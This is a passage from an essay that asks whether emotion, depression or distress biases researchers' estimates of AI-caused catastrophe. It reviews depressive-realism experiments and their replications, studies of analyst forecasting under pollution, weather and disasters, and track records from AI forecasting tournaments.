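
People can also have emotional reasons to expect the worst. Someone who braces for bad exam results suffers less if she fails and is pleasantly surprised if she passes. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues found pessimism when participants could win money, which would fit a wish to avoid disappointment. With AI, bracing makes more sense for the setbacks that might come before extinction than for extinction itself, which would leave nobody to feel disappointed. A campaigner who has told himself that governments will never regulate AI is better prepared if a bill fails.

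Wanting something badly can also make people pessimistic by drawing their attention to obstacles. In an experiment by Krizan and Windschitl, participants earned more if their teammate won a trivia contest. They were too confident about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They may have thought about how little their teammate knew and forgotten that the opponent probably knew as little. Someone who badly wants AI to go well may similarly dwell on how hard it is to control a superhuman system and give too little thought to how hard it would be for that system to defeat humanity.

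People on internet forums about AI risk have proposed further motives for pessimism. One is relief from ordinary duties. If the world is about to end, there is no point in cleaning the bedroom, saving for a pension or repairing a friendship, so people who find these things hard may welcome a reason to stop trying. Another is that expecting doom gives life meaning. A programmer with a dull job can feel like one of the few who see what is coming, and find friends who see it too. Some commenters add that stories of total ruin or salvation spread easily, because the stakes hold people's attention and nobody can feel the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and no chance.

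These suggestions are plausible for some individuals, but their supporters offer anecdotes rather than measurements. A high p(doom) can also make people feel obliged to act. One forum poster who put the risk at 80% felt he ought to reorganise his life around preventing it. He said he would like to live in a world where the figure was 5%, because he would probably not feel responsible for it. A week later he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 40%. He explained that he had been counting every future he dreaded as doom, including some in which humanity survived, which accounts for his 80% without any hidden wish.

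The argument about meaning applies equally to optimists, since a person who expects AI to cure all disease also has an exciting story and a community that shares it. A liking for doomed worlds also doesn't easily explain why someone like Bengio, who already had a distinguished career and a purpose he believed in, came to fear his own work. Whether such a motive would count against the belief is a separate question. Either way, the forum writers sensibly recommend doing empirical research, which involves plenty of mundane work, and keeping friends outside the field.

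### Money and status

Critics often conflate emotional motives with financial and status motives. An executive whose shares would lose value if the public took extinction seriously has a financial reason to give a low estimate, and a researcher whose grants depend on public concern has a financial reason to give a high one. Either might misreport what they believe, as Coxon accused executives of doing. Either might also come to believe the convenient estimate, in which case money would have caused motivated reasoning without any fear or guilt.

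According to Time, Bengio was never tempted by the higher salaries in industry, so money is a poor explanation for his years of disregarding AI's risks. His wish to think well of his life's work is a better one, and a change in pay would not have removed it. Since 2023 his reputation has depended partly on his warnings, which gives him a new motive to maintain them. To separate the effects of money and guilt, a researcher could follow people who leave AI companies and sell their shares. If money had kept their estimates low, the estimates should rise after the sale. If guilt had, they might stay low for years, because selling shares would not change the work these people had done.

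## Depressive realism and the attempts to replicate it

Depressive realism is the hypothesis that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than others do. If most people's judgments lean slightly towards what they hope for, a low mood might cancel that bias. A researcher with a low mood and a high p(doom) could therefore answer a charge of bias by arguing that her mood lets her see a danger her cheerful colleagues miss. The idea began with experiments in which students pressed a button and watched a light.

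### The button and the light

The psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published the experiments in 1979. They were testing the theory that depressed people feel helpless and so underestimate how much their actions matter. The four experiments involved 288 students, half of them depressed according to a symptom questionnaire. In each round, a student either pressed a button or did not, and a green light then came on or stayed off. After a series of rounds, the student estimated how much control pressing the button had given them over the light.

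The true amount of control is the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light given press) − P(light given no press)

If the light comes on in 75% of the rounds with a press and 25% of those without, control is 50 percentage points. If pressing makes no difference, control is zero, however often the light comes on. Suppose a student presses in half of 40 rounds and sees this:

| What she did | Rounds | Light came on | Share |
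|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Did not press | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Her control is 75% − 75% = 0. But the light came on in 30 of the 40 rounds, 15 times just after she pressed the button, so she could easily believe that the button worked. Psychologists call this mistake the illusion of control. In some of the experiments, Alloy and Abramson also made money depend on the light, which made it welcome or unwelcome. The table compares the two groups' judgments with the truth.

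| Situation | Depressed students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| No control, light rare | Accurate | Accurate |
| No control, light frequent or welcome | Accurate | Thought they had control |
| Real control, light unwelcome | Accurate | Underestimated their control |

The depressed students' accuracy was surprising because helplessness theory predicted that they would underestimate their control. The other students' mistakes were mostly flattering to themselves. They overestimated their control over the light when they wanted it to come on and underestimated it when they didn't. An AI executive with the same bias would credit her safety team for a year without incidents and blame a bad year on luck.

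These experiments and many later ones counted anyone who scored at least 9 out of 63 on the questionnaire as depressed, according to *Depressive Realism* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2009). That cutoff picks out students who feel low, few of whom would be psychiatric patients.

### Other reasons for the depressed students' accuracy

Depressed students may have given more accurate answers because they saw more balanced data. A student who badly wants the light to come on will press in nearly every round. If she presses in 36 rounds out of 40 and the light comes on 75% of the time, she sees it follow her press 27 times and has only four rounds in which to see what happens when she doesn't press. A listless student who presses 20 times sees the light follow her press 15 times and has 20 rounds for comparison.

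Blanco and colleagues compare the eager student to an athlete who performs a lucky ritual before every competition and wins 80% of the time. Because the athlete never skips the ritual, he cannot discover that he would win just as often without it. Similarly, if an AI company gives all its models the same safety training and none of them misbehaves, it cannot tell from their behavior alone whether the training made a difference.

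To test the idea, Blanco and colleagues asked 66 anonymous internet volunteers to make a blue flash reappear quickly by pressing the space bar, but the flashes followed a fixed schedule. The 25 volunteers with more depressive symptoms pressed in fewer rounds and claimed less control than the other 41. Across all 66, those who pressed more thought they had more control (correlation of 0.32).

Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, then repeated the experiment with 49 students. The more depressed students again claimed less control, though the result was only borderline significant. Once the researchers accounted for how often each student pressed, the relationship almost disappeared (the standardised coefficient fell from −0.27 to −0.06). In their second study, with 198 people, they used instructions to change how often participants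 pressed, and mood then no longer predicted judgments of control. On this account, the depressed students reasoned no better than anyone else, but they were less eager for the light, so they pressed less often and saw more of what happened when they didn't press.

Depressed people may also pay less attention to how often the light comes on. Most people think they have more control over a frequent light than a rare one, even when they control neither, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*. Depressed people show little or none of this tendency. That could be a sign of clear thinking, but someone who always answers "hardly any" will also be right whenever the true answer is zero. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to include buttons that work. Alloy and Abramson did this, and their depressed students judged their control over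 those buttons accurately too.

*Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found that patients diagnosed with major depression did worse on the same kind of test and underestimated control that they really had. When they seemed more accurate than other people, as with a button that did nothing, this was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found no depressive realism in another clinical sample, even when the researchers encouraged patients to dwell on their feelings, and the illusion of control remained as robust as before.

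A more surprising explanation is that students may count the pauses between rounds, when nobody presses the button and the light stays off. Suppose a student in the example above counts each of 40 pauses as another occasion on which she did not press. By her count, the light came on in 15 of 60 such occasions, or 25%, so she estimates her control at 75% − 25% = 50 points. Her estimate would be accurate for the whole session, including the pauses, although it is wrong for the rounds alone.

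In *Depressive realism and outcome density bias*, Msetfi, Murphy and colleagues (2005) varied the length of the pauses. Depressed and nondepressed students gave different answers only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. The researchers concluded that depressed people take in less of the background to what they are judging, which would make depressive realism a kind of cognitive distortion. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* goes further and describes the nondepressed participants in the long-pause condition as correct to think they had control. This seems too generous, since a student who cannot press during a pause learns nothing from it about whether pressing helps. But the dispute makes it harder to say which group was realistic.

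The effect also depends on other details of the procedure. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* reported two experiments, with 46 and 60 students, in which the effect appeared only when "not pressing" was an explicit option. In 1985 Victor Benassi and Heike Mahler found that the effect reversed with an observer in the room, and depressed students thought they had more control than the others did. If an observer can reverse the effect, it is unlikely to reflect a general ability to see things accurately.

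### Pooling the evidence

*Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012), the first meta-analysis of the effect, combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants from the United States, Canada, England, Spain and Israel. The studies went far beyond experiments with buttons and lights. The overall effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was −0.07, where a negative number means that depressed people were less biased towards optimism. This effect is tiny. In a random pair of one depressed and one nondepressed participant, the depressed one would give the less optimistic judgment about 52% of the time.

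Moore and Fresco compared people's judgments with reality and found that both depressed and non-depressed participants were too optimistic on average. The bias was 0.29 for participants who were not depressed and 0.14 for those who were. Optimism in the depressed group is not what either admirers or critics of gloomy people tend to expect.

The result also depended on how researchers had measured realism. Experimenters who program a light know exactly how much control a student has over it. Other studies had no such standard. A psychologist might ask students how well they came across in a conversation and compare their answers with the opinions of observers, who could be wrong themselves. The effect was −0.15 in studies without an objective standard and −0.03 in studies with one. Anyone who wants to apply depressive realism to p(doom) should worry that the effect nearly vanishes when researchers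 can check who was right.

Studies that identified depression with questionnaires were also more likely to find depressive realism than studies that used structured interviews, where the effect was −0.04. (Moore and Fresco's abstract gives the questionnaire figure as 0.16, which contradicts the sentence it appears in, so a minus sign is probably missing.) Across types of task, the effect ranged from −0.09 to 0.14, so in some tasks the depressed participants were the more optimistic ones.

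A much larger meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), has since found a small effect in the other direction. Across 151 samples with 33,043 participants, depressed people were less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. The two results are compatible, since a person can be less optimistic than others and also less accurate if they are too pessimistic. Both effects are so close to zero that knowing whether someone is depressed gives hardly any information about how good their judgments are in general.

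Yeung and colleagues found larger differences between kinds of judgment. Depressive realism was more likely when people judged their control over something, when the question was about themselves, and when the task required complex analysis. Distortion was more likely when the task was simple, concerned something other than the participant, or involved ambiguous social information, and when the depression was severe. The university's press release, published by Asia Research News as *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, gives lie detection as an example of a complex task that people in a depressive mood did better, and reading other people's emotions as one they did worse. The headline fits only part of the findings, because the overall effect was a loss of accuracy.

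An estimate of p(doom) has features from both lists. It requires complex analysis, which should favour a mildly depressed researcher, but it is a judgment about the world rather than about herself, which should count against her. These averages cannot show which feature matters more. Yeung and colleagues also found distortion more often in papers that did not mention depressive realism, so psychologists' expectations may have influenced how they designed or reported their studies.

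The original, narrower claim about control has more support, as Yeung and colleagues' comparison of tasks suggests. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* also found the effect in an experiment. People with few depressive symptoms rated their control over an uncontrollable outcome at 14.90 on average, while those with more symptoms rated it at 1.16. But this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and published studies will exaggerate an effect if researchers tend not to publish the studies that fail to find it.

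### The 2022 replication

Dev, Moore and colleagues reduced that risk in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) by registering their plan before collecting any data. They tested 134 undergraduates and 246 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants completed questionnaires about depression, anxiety and other aspects of mental health, then played 40 rounds of a game like the one from 1979. In each round they chose whether to press a button, and either a lightbulb or a black box appeared on the screen.

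Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes how Dev and colleagues divided each sample among three versions of the game. In two of them the button did nothing, and the light came on in either a quarter or three-quarters of the rounds. In the third, participants had some control, and the light came on three-quarters of the time after a press. The researchers asked participants both during the game and at the end how much control they had, so they could compare the answers. As a separate test of realism, participants took an intelligence test and estimated their own scores.

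Depressive realism appeared in neither sample. Among the online participants, those with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control more, the reverse of the 1979 result. Dev and colleagues suspect that anxiety, which often accompanies depression, may explain this. Among the undergraduates, symptoms made little difference. Depression was also unrelated to how much people overestimated their intelligence scores. Don Moore, a Berkeley psychologist (not the Moore of the 2012 meta-analysis), said the results had undermined his belief in depressive realism.

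Alloy replied that her findings still stood. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* (2022), she objected that Dev and colleagues had repeated only one of the four original experiments, the second, which had the least robust findings. They had also asked participants about the light repeatedly during the game, which could prompt people to notice what happens when they do not press, whereas she and Abramson had waited until the end. And the new team had measured depression in advance, rather than on the day as Alloy and Abramson had, so some participants' moods might have changed by the time they played.

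Her best objection is that the nondepressed participants in 2022 showed no illusion of control. Depressive realism claims that depressed people avoid a common mistake, and if hardly anyone makes the mistake, they cannot do better than others. A defender of the replication can answer that the missing illusion also weakens the theory, because if small changes to a computer game are enough to remove it, psychologists have less reason to think that cheerful people generally have it and apply it to questions like the future of AI. The objection also does not apply to the intelligence test, where depressed people again showed no more realism than others.

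Alloy added that the effect had always depended on particular conditions. She called the popular version, in which depressed people simply see the world more accurately, "too broad and general a statement", and her critics agree. A gloomy AI researcher would need that version to be true to argue that low mood makes their estimates more accurate. Brian Nosek, who coordinated a large project to replicate psychological findings, called the new study solid but said that "no replication is definitive". The most reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole is that mildly depressed people sometimes claim less control than others do over a button that does nothing, for reasons that may have little to do with insight.

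### From a light to a forecast

Judging whether a button works is very different from forecasting what will happen to the world, because the student at the button sees the result of each action within seconds and can repeat the test dozens of times. Nobody can observe 20 civilisations that tried to control advanced AI and 20 that did not. If depressed students did well because they pressed less and so gathered better data, their advantage could not carry over to p(doom), since forecasters cannot get such data by acting less.

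The experiments are most relevant to a researcher's view of her own influence. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% without her team's work and 10% with it, when the work actually lowers the risk only to 19%. Her p(doom) of 10% is too low because of an illusion of control, and a mildly depressed colleague might avoid that error. But for his own estimate to be accurate, he would also need to be right about the 20%, and no experiment with a light tests how well depressed people estimate such a probability. He might also be realistic about how little one team can do but much too pessimistic about what governments and companies could achieve together.

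Using depressive realism to defend a high p(doom) also assumes part of the conclusion. Alloy and Abramson could call their depressed students realistic because they had set up the light and knew when the button did nothing. Nobody has that knowledge about AI. Researchers who feel helpless will have been right if humans turn out to have no control over very advanced systems, and misled by that feeling if careful work can keep such systems under control. Even if they are right, it may be for the same poor reasons as the patients who applied the wrong rule to a useless button.

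The failed replication also does not support critics who think despair inflates p(doom) estimates. Dev and colleagues found that people with depressive symptoms were as likely as others, or in one sample more likely, to overrate their control over a light. That kind of error would make a researcher overconfident in safety measures and lower her p(doom). Studies that score people's predictions of real events are better evidence for either view.

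## Whether distressed or pessimistic forecasters predict less accurately

Researchers can test whether distress makes people worse forecasters by measuring how people feel, asking them for predictions and checking those predictions against what happens. Psychologists have done this with events in people's own lives, and depressed participants have generally predicted less accurately. Economists have studied professional forecasters when something unrelated to their work was likely to upset them, with mixed results. For AI, researchers can use the available track records to test only whether pessimistic forecasters are less accurate, not whether distressed ones are.

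### Predictions about one's own life

In 1991 David Dunning and Amber Story published two studies in which depressed and nondepressed students predicted what they would do, and what would happen to them, in their academic and social lives. The students also said how sure they were of each prediction. A student who is 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

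Both groups were overconfident, but the depressed students were more so because fewer of their predictions came true. One reason was that they predicted unusual events more often. They were also wrong more often when they predicted that something good would happen or that something bad would not, so some of their wrong predictions were too hopeful.

For *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) used internet announcements to recruit 153 people whose depressive symptoms ranged widely in severity. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 events would happen to them in the next 30 days, then reported a month later which ones had. People with more severe symptoms made predictions that were more pessimistic than was justified by what happened to them.

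Comparing people's predictions with their own outcomes matters because depressed people may really have worse months. A man who expects to quarrel with his wife isn't too pessimistic if they do quarrel. The method's weakness is that participants reported the outcomes themselves. A depressed person might remember the quarrels better than the pleasant evenings, but that would make gloomy predictions look more accurate, so it can't explain why they looked too gloomy.

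An Ohio State University thesis, *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), replicated the link between symptoms and biased predictions. In a newer study, described in PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias rather than a realistic view of the world*, 372 adults judged 20 pleasant events, such as receiving a gift, and 20 unpleasant ones, such as getting a headache. Depressed people were again too pessimistic. But the participants had either very few symptoms or a great many, so the study can't show how people with mild symptoms would have done. If cheerful people are slightly too hopeful and severely depressed people are too gloomy, some people in between will have little bias even if they know no more about their future than anyone else.

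These results count against depressive realism even on the kind of question that should favour it. In Yeung and colleagues' meta-analysis, depressed people were more likely to be realistic when a question was about themselves, yet here they predicted their own lives badly. The results apply less easily to AI, because people can help make predictions about their own lives come true. Someone who expects a dull party may stay at home, or go and talk to nobody. A researcher's pessimism has far less influence over whether AI causes a catastrophe.

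### How pessimism can win or lose

A tendency to expect the worst is neither accurate nor inaccurate in itself. Suppose two people forecast a long list of possible disasters. The optimist gives every disaster a 5% chance and the pessimist gives every one 15%. If a share q of the disasters happen, someone who always answers p has an expected Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

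Lower scores are better. The term q(1 − q) is the same for both forecasters. The term (p − q)² depends on how far the forecast p is from the true rate q, so a forecast five points too high raises the score by the same amount as one five points too low.

| Share of disasters that happen | Optimist (always 5%) | Pessimist (always 15%) | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0575 | Optimist |
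| 10% | 0.0925 | 0.0925 | Neither |
| 20% | 0.1825 | 0.1625 | Pessimist |

The pessimist is more accurate whenever more than 10% of the disasters happen, because 10% is halfway between the two forecasts. If disasters are common enough, he can be more accurate without having any more insight. If one researcher's p(doom) is 5% and another's is 20%, the halfway point is 12.5%. We can't tell which of them is closer without knowing whether a perfectly informed judge would give a probability above or below 12.5%, which is what they disagree about.

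Good forecasters also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half the disasters on a list have an 18% chance of happening and the other half have a 2% chance. A calm forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each one 10% and has an expected Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. A gloomy forecaster who can tell them apart, but adds five points to everything, gives 23% and 7%. Her expected score is 0.086, so she is more accurate despite her bias. Showing that distressed people are too pessimistic therefore doesn't show whether they are worse forecasters. Distress would reduce their accuracy more if it stopped them from telling likely disasters from unlikely ones.

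### Financial analysts on bad days

Dong, Fisman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Pollution, Affect, and Forecasting Bias*, studied 726 Chinese financial analysts who visited companies in 105 cities between 2009 and 2015. They compared the air quality on the day of each visit with the 3,824 earnings forecasts the analysts issued in the following 15 days.

They measured optimism as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, divided by the share price. If a share costs 20 yuan and an analyst forecasts earnings of 1 yuan but the company earns 0.60, the analyst's optimism is 2%. The average was 2.05%, so analysts overestimated earnings on average.

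Analysts who visited companies on more polluted days issued lower forecasts. A one-standard-deviation rise in pollution was associated with forecasts about 0.17 percentage points lower. Forecasts were more than one percentage point lower after visits in severe pollution than after visits in good or excellent air, a difference of about half the average amount by which forecasts exceeded actual results. Pollution five to ten days before or after the visit made no difference once Dong and colleagues controlled for pollution on the day itself. Company executives did not speak more negatively on polluted days, which suggests that the pollution affected the analysts. But nobody measured the analysts' moods, so the explanation that pollution made them feel worse is an inference.

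Because the forecasts had been too high, pollution brought them closer to actual earnings on average. The optimism scores had a mean of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 3.49, so their average squared error was 2.05² + 3.49², or about 16.4. If severe pollution lowered every forecast by exactly one point and changed nothing else, the error would fall to about 13.3. Dong and colleagues warn that pollution did not necessarily improve the forecasts, because analysts who depend on managers for information may have good reason to be too optimistic. Even if it did, the smog gave analysts no information about profits, and the same gloom would have made forecasts less accurate in a year when they were already too low.

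In the same study, pollution affected long-range forecasts more than short-range ones, probably because long-range forecasts involve more guesswork. Estimates of human extinction involve even more. The effect was strongest in forecasts issued soon after the visit. It disappeared when analysts from competing firms visited on the same day, but not when the other visitors were colleagues. Experienced and highly rated analysts showed no clear resistance to the effect, but the study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out some resistance.

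Bad weather seems to have a similar effect in America. In *Do weather induced moods affect processing earnings news* (2017), deHaan and colleagues compared analysts responding to the same company announcement in different weather. Those in unpleasant weather were more pessimistic and slower to respond. The study covered 636,000 observations of 5,456 analysts from 1997 to 2004, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts*. In bad weather, analysts were 9 to 18% less likely to issue an annual forecast, a recommendation or a target price. Dong and colleagues found no effect of weather in China, though they suggest that severe pollution may have masked it. Weather usually changes people's moods very little, so the American result needs more support before anyone relies on it.

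Analysts near terrorist attacks and mass shootings also issued more pessimistic forecasts than the consensus, according to *Terrorist Attacks, Analyst Sentiment, and Earnings Forecasts*. The effect was stronger nearer the attack and in places with little crime, and the pessimism returned around the first and second anniversaries. Anniversaries bring back the feeling without adding any information about companies, so the returning pessimism is good evidence that emotion was responsible. But comparing these forecasts with the consensus can't show which were more accurate. If the consensus was too optimistic, as it was in China, the frightened analysts could have been closer to the truth.

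Two studies of natural disasters measured forecasting accuracy, with conflicting results. Fox School of Business' *Climatic Disasters and Distracted Analysts* describes research by Mao and colleagues on 22 major American disasters. For three months afterwards, analysts in the affected areas made less accurate forecasts and kept up their output by repeating earlier predictions, which Mao and colleagues attribute to distraction. But Faralli (2024), in *What Drives Beliefs about Climate Risks*, found that American analysts became more accurate for up to a year and a half after experiencing extreme weather. The improvement was greater for companies with high climate risks, which suggests that the analysts learned from the experience.

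A serious incident at an AI researcher's own laboratory could affect the accuracy of her forecasts in two opposing ways. She might be too shaken to read anything new for weeks, but she might also better understand how safety measures fail. Whether her forecasts became more or less accurate would depend on which effect was larger, which could not be judged from how distressed she was.

Bad conditions may also harm forecasts by making people less active. In *Air pollution and analyst information production*, analysts exposed to the heaviest pollution were 14% less likely to revise their forecasts than those working in cleaner air. Together with the weather study, this suggests that low mood can harm forecasts in a way unrelated to pessimism. A researcher who feels too low to revisit her p(doom) may keep an estimate that was reasonable two years ago but is now too high or too low.

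### People who habitually predict disaster

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested whether a pessimistic outlook makes people worse forecasters. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Some habitually expected disasters, such as the exhaustion of the world's resources, while others were equally sure that markets and inventors would find a substitute for anything that ran out.

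Being an optimist or a pessimist made little difference to the experts' accuracy, but how they reasoned mattered much more. Those who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ideas and were ready to doubt them, especially in long-range forecasts. The experts with one big idea tended to give large changes too high a probability, whether welcome or not. A researcher who derives a p(doom) of 95% from a single argument about the nature of intelligence resembles them, as does one who derives 0.1% from the single idea that AI is only a tool.

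Some experts replied that they had exaggerated dangers on purpose, because failing to warn of a disaster is worse than raising a false alarm. Harris explains the estimates about the farmer's deadly apples the same way. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to penalise false alarms less, the gap between the two styles of reasoning shrank but generally did not disappear. The defence therefore has some merit, but it can't excuse a forecaster who raises the alarm about everything, because his warnings don't help anyone decide which danger to deal with first.

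Tetlock measured how people thought, not how they felt, and later forecasting tournaments have mostly done the same. From 2011 to 2015 he and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that the most accurate forecasters tended to score well on reasoning tests, know more about politics, be more open-minded and update their forecasts more often. Far less is known about whether anxious or depressed forecasters do worse. If frequent updating helps make people accurate, distress could harm their forecasts by leaving them less energy to update. Distress could also make some people drop out of a tournament, and those who stayed would then make distressed people look like better forecasters than they are.

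### Track records on AI

Although nobody can score a p(doom) in advance, researchers can score shorter-term forecasts by the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* does this for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022. The experts estimated a much higher chance of extinction by AI than the superforecasters did. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

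Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four tests.

| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

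If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true ratio must be much smaller, because one unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models could produce all four. A person can also expect rapid progress without expecting catastrophe. The results are a reason to take the more worried group seriously about how capable AI will become, but they don't test its views on whether people can control AI.

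Across all 38 questions, the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. But many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. One was about the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which experts expected to be $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected to be $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. A comparison limited to AI questions would be more relevant, though it would rest on only a handful of results.

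Another measure from the tournament looks worse for pessimists. Participants also predicted each other's forecasts, on the theory that someone who understands the opposing arguments can predict the other side's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

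These differences are large, but they may be weak evidence about extinction. People tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants privately give 1%, someone who gives 30% and assumes this will predict the others' answers badly, while someone who gives 1% will do well without understanding anyone's arguments. A minority view would then look like poor judgment even if it were correct. The measure is more useful as a warning to anyone with an extreme p(doom) who cannot explain why most informed people disagree.

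Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had a high p(doom). If pessimism generally distorted their judgment, they should have overestimated danger. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas, but OpenAI stopped rating one of them, persuasion. For the other three, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The largest error was underestimating the chance that the weapons rating would rise.

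Three questions are very few, and one of the answers is debatable. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it classified such risks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*). The forecasters also made errors in the other direction. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. They also underestimated AI revenue, expecting three leading companies to have a combined annualised total of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. This mix of errors doesn't look like a general tendency to expect the worst.

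Epoch AI also compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison is a poor substitute for one between high and low p(doom)s, since a person can expect such machines soon and think they'll be safe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also invited people to forecast this year's progress, and the results will provide another test after December.

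Even a perfect record on short-term questions might do little to settle the disagreement over AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, because most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

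All these AI records test pessimism, not distress, and even a cheerful researcher can have a p(doom) of 40%. To test distress, the organisers of a yearly AI survey could add a short mood questionnaire and compare the accuracy of distressed and undistressed people with similar p(doom)s. With 421 respondents, even if exactly half were distressed, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 0.27 standard deviations. The average difference in Yeung and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.09, and detecting one that small would take about 1,900 people in each group.

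## Whether distress raises estimates or estimates cause distress

If a survey found that distressed AI researchers had higher p(doom)s than calm ones, sceptics would say that distress had raised the estimates, and pessimists would reply that anyone who sincerely expects a catastrophe will be unhappy about it. A survey taken on a single day could not show which explanation was right, because it would not show whether the distress or the high estimates came first.

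### Five explanations

Five explanations of such a correlation are plausible, and each predicts a different pattern over time.

| Explanation | What should happen over time |
|---|---|
| Distress raises estimates | A person's mood worsens, then her p(doom) rises. When she recovers, it falls again. |
| Estimates cause distress | Her p(doom) rises, usually after new evidence, then her mood worsens. Treating her mood leaves the estimate where it was. |
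| Each feeds the other | Either can move first, and the other then follows. |
| A third factor drives both | If the factor is stable, like neuroticism, the same people have high distress and high estimates year after year. If it changes, like workload, the two rise and fall together. |
| The field attracts anxious people | People who join are already more anxious than their peers. Their estimates rise after they join, even if their mood stays the same. |

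If fear and p(doom) raise each other, the feedback continues without limit only if the strengths of the two links multiply to one or more. Suppose bad news adds 1 to a researcher's log-odds, raising her p(doom) from 10% to 23%. Suppose also that each unit of log-odds worsens her mood by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of low mood adds 0.34 to her log-odds, about as much as a sad newspaper story did in Johnson and Tversky's experiments. Her worse mood then adds 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.1, to her log-odds, which worsens her mood a little more, and so on. The total increase in log-odds is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1, so her p(doom) settles at roughly 25%, two percentage points higher than it would be without the feedback.

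If AI safety attracts anxious people, surveying only people in the field could be misleading. Suppose that out of 1,000 computer science students, 200 are anxious and 200 have a high p(doom), with no connection between the two. Forty students are in both groups. If everyone who is anxious or has a high p(doom) goes into AI safety, the field gains 360 people. Only 40 of the 200 anxious people have a high p(doom), compared with all 160 of the calm ones. A survey of these 360 people would make anxiety appear to lower estimates, even though it had no effect among the students.

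Workload can also explain why distress and high estimates occur together, but it is a difficult explanation to test because a heavy workload can itself be evidence of risk. Suppose a safety tester has three days to examine a model before its release. She sleeps badly and feels wretched. She also concludes from the deadline that her company is careless, so she raises her p(doom). Her distress and her estimate rise together, but neither causes the other. Working the same hours on a billing system would have made her just as tired without teaching her anything about the danger of AI.

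Coxon's report that laboratory staff are frightened fits most of these explanations. According to The News International, he sees "a strong chance" that AI will wipe out humanity within a few years unless companies slow down, and colleagues could be frightened because they agree with him. But they may also be frightened because they are exhausted, or because they were anxious people before they were hired.

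### Surveys of the public

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed the American public about both personality and AI doom. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that they recruited 402 US residents online in June 2023. Participants answered questionnaires about their personality, loneliness, self-esteem and social skills, and said how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

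Most participants disagreed with the gloomy statements. People who were more neurotic or lonely had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while people who were more agreeable, sociable or comfortable with technology had more favourable ones. This is consistent with distress raising estimates, but it is weak evidence for it. The participants were not AI researchers, and they rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities. Neurotic people also worry more about most things, so they would agree more readily with a sentence that begins "I worry" even if they thought an AI takeover no more likely than anyone else did.

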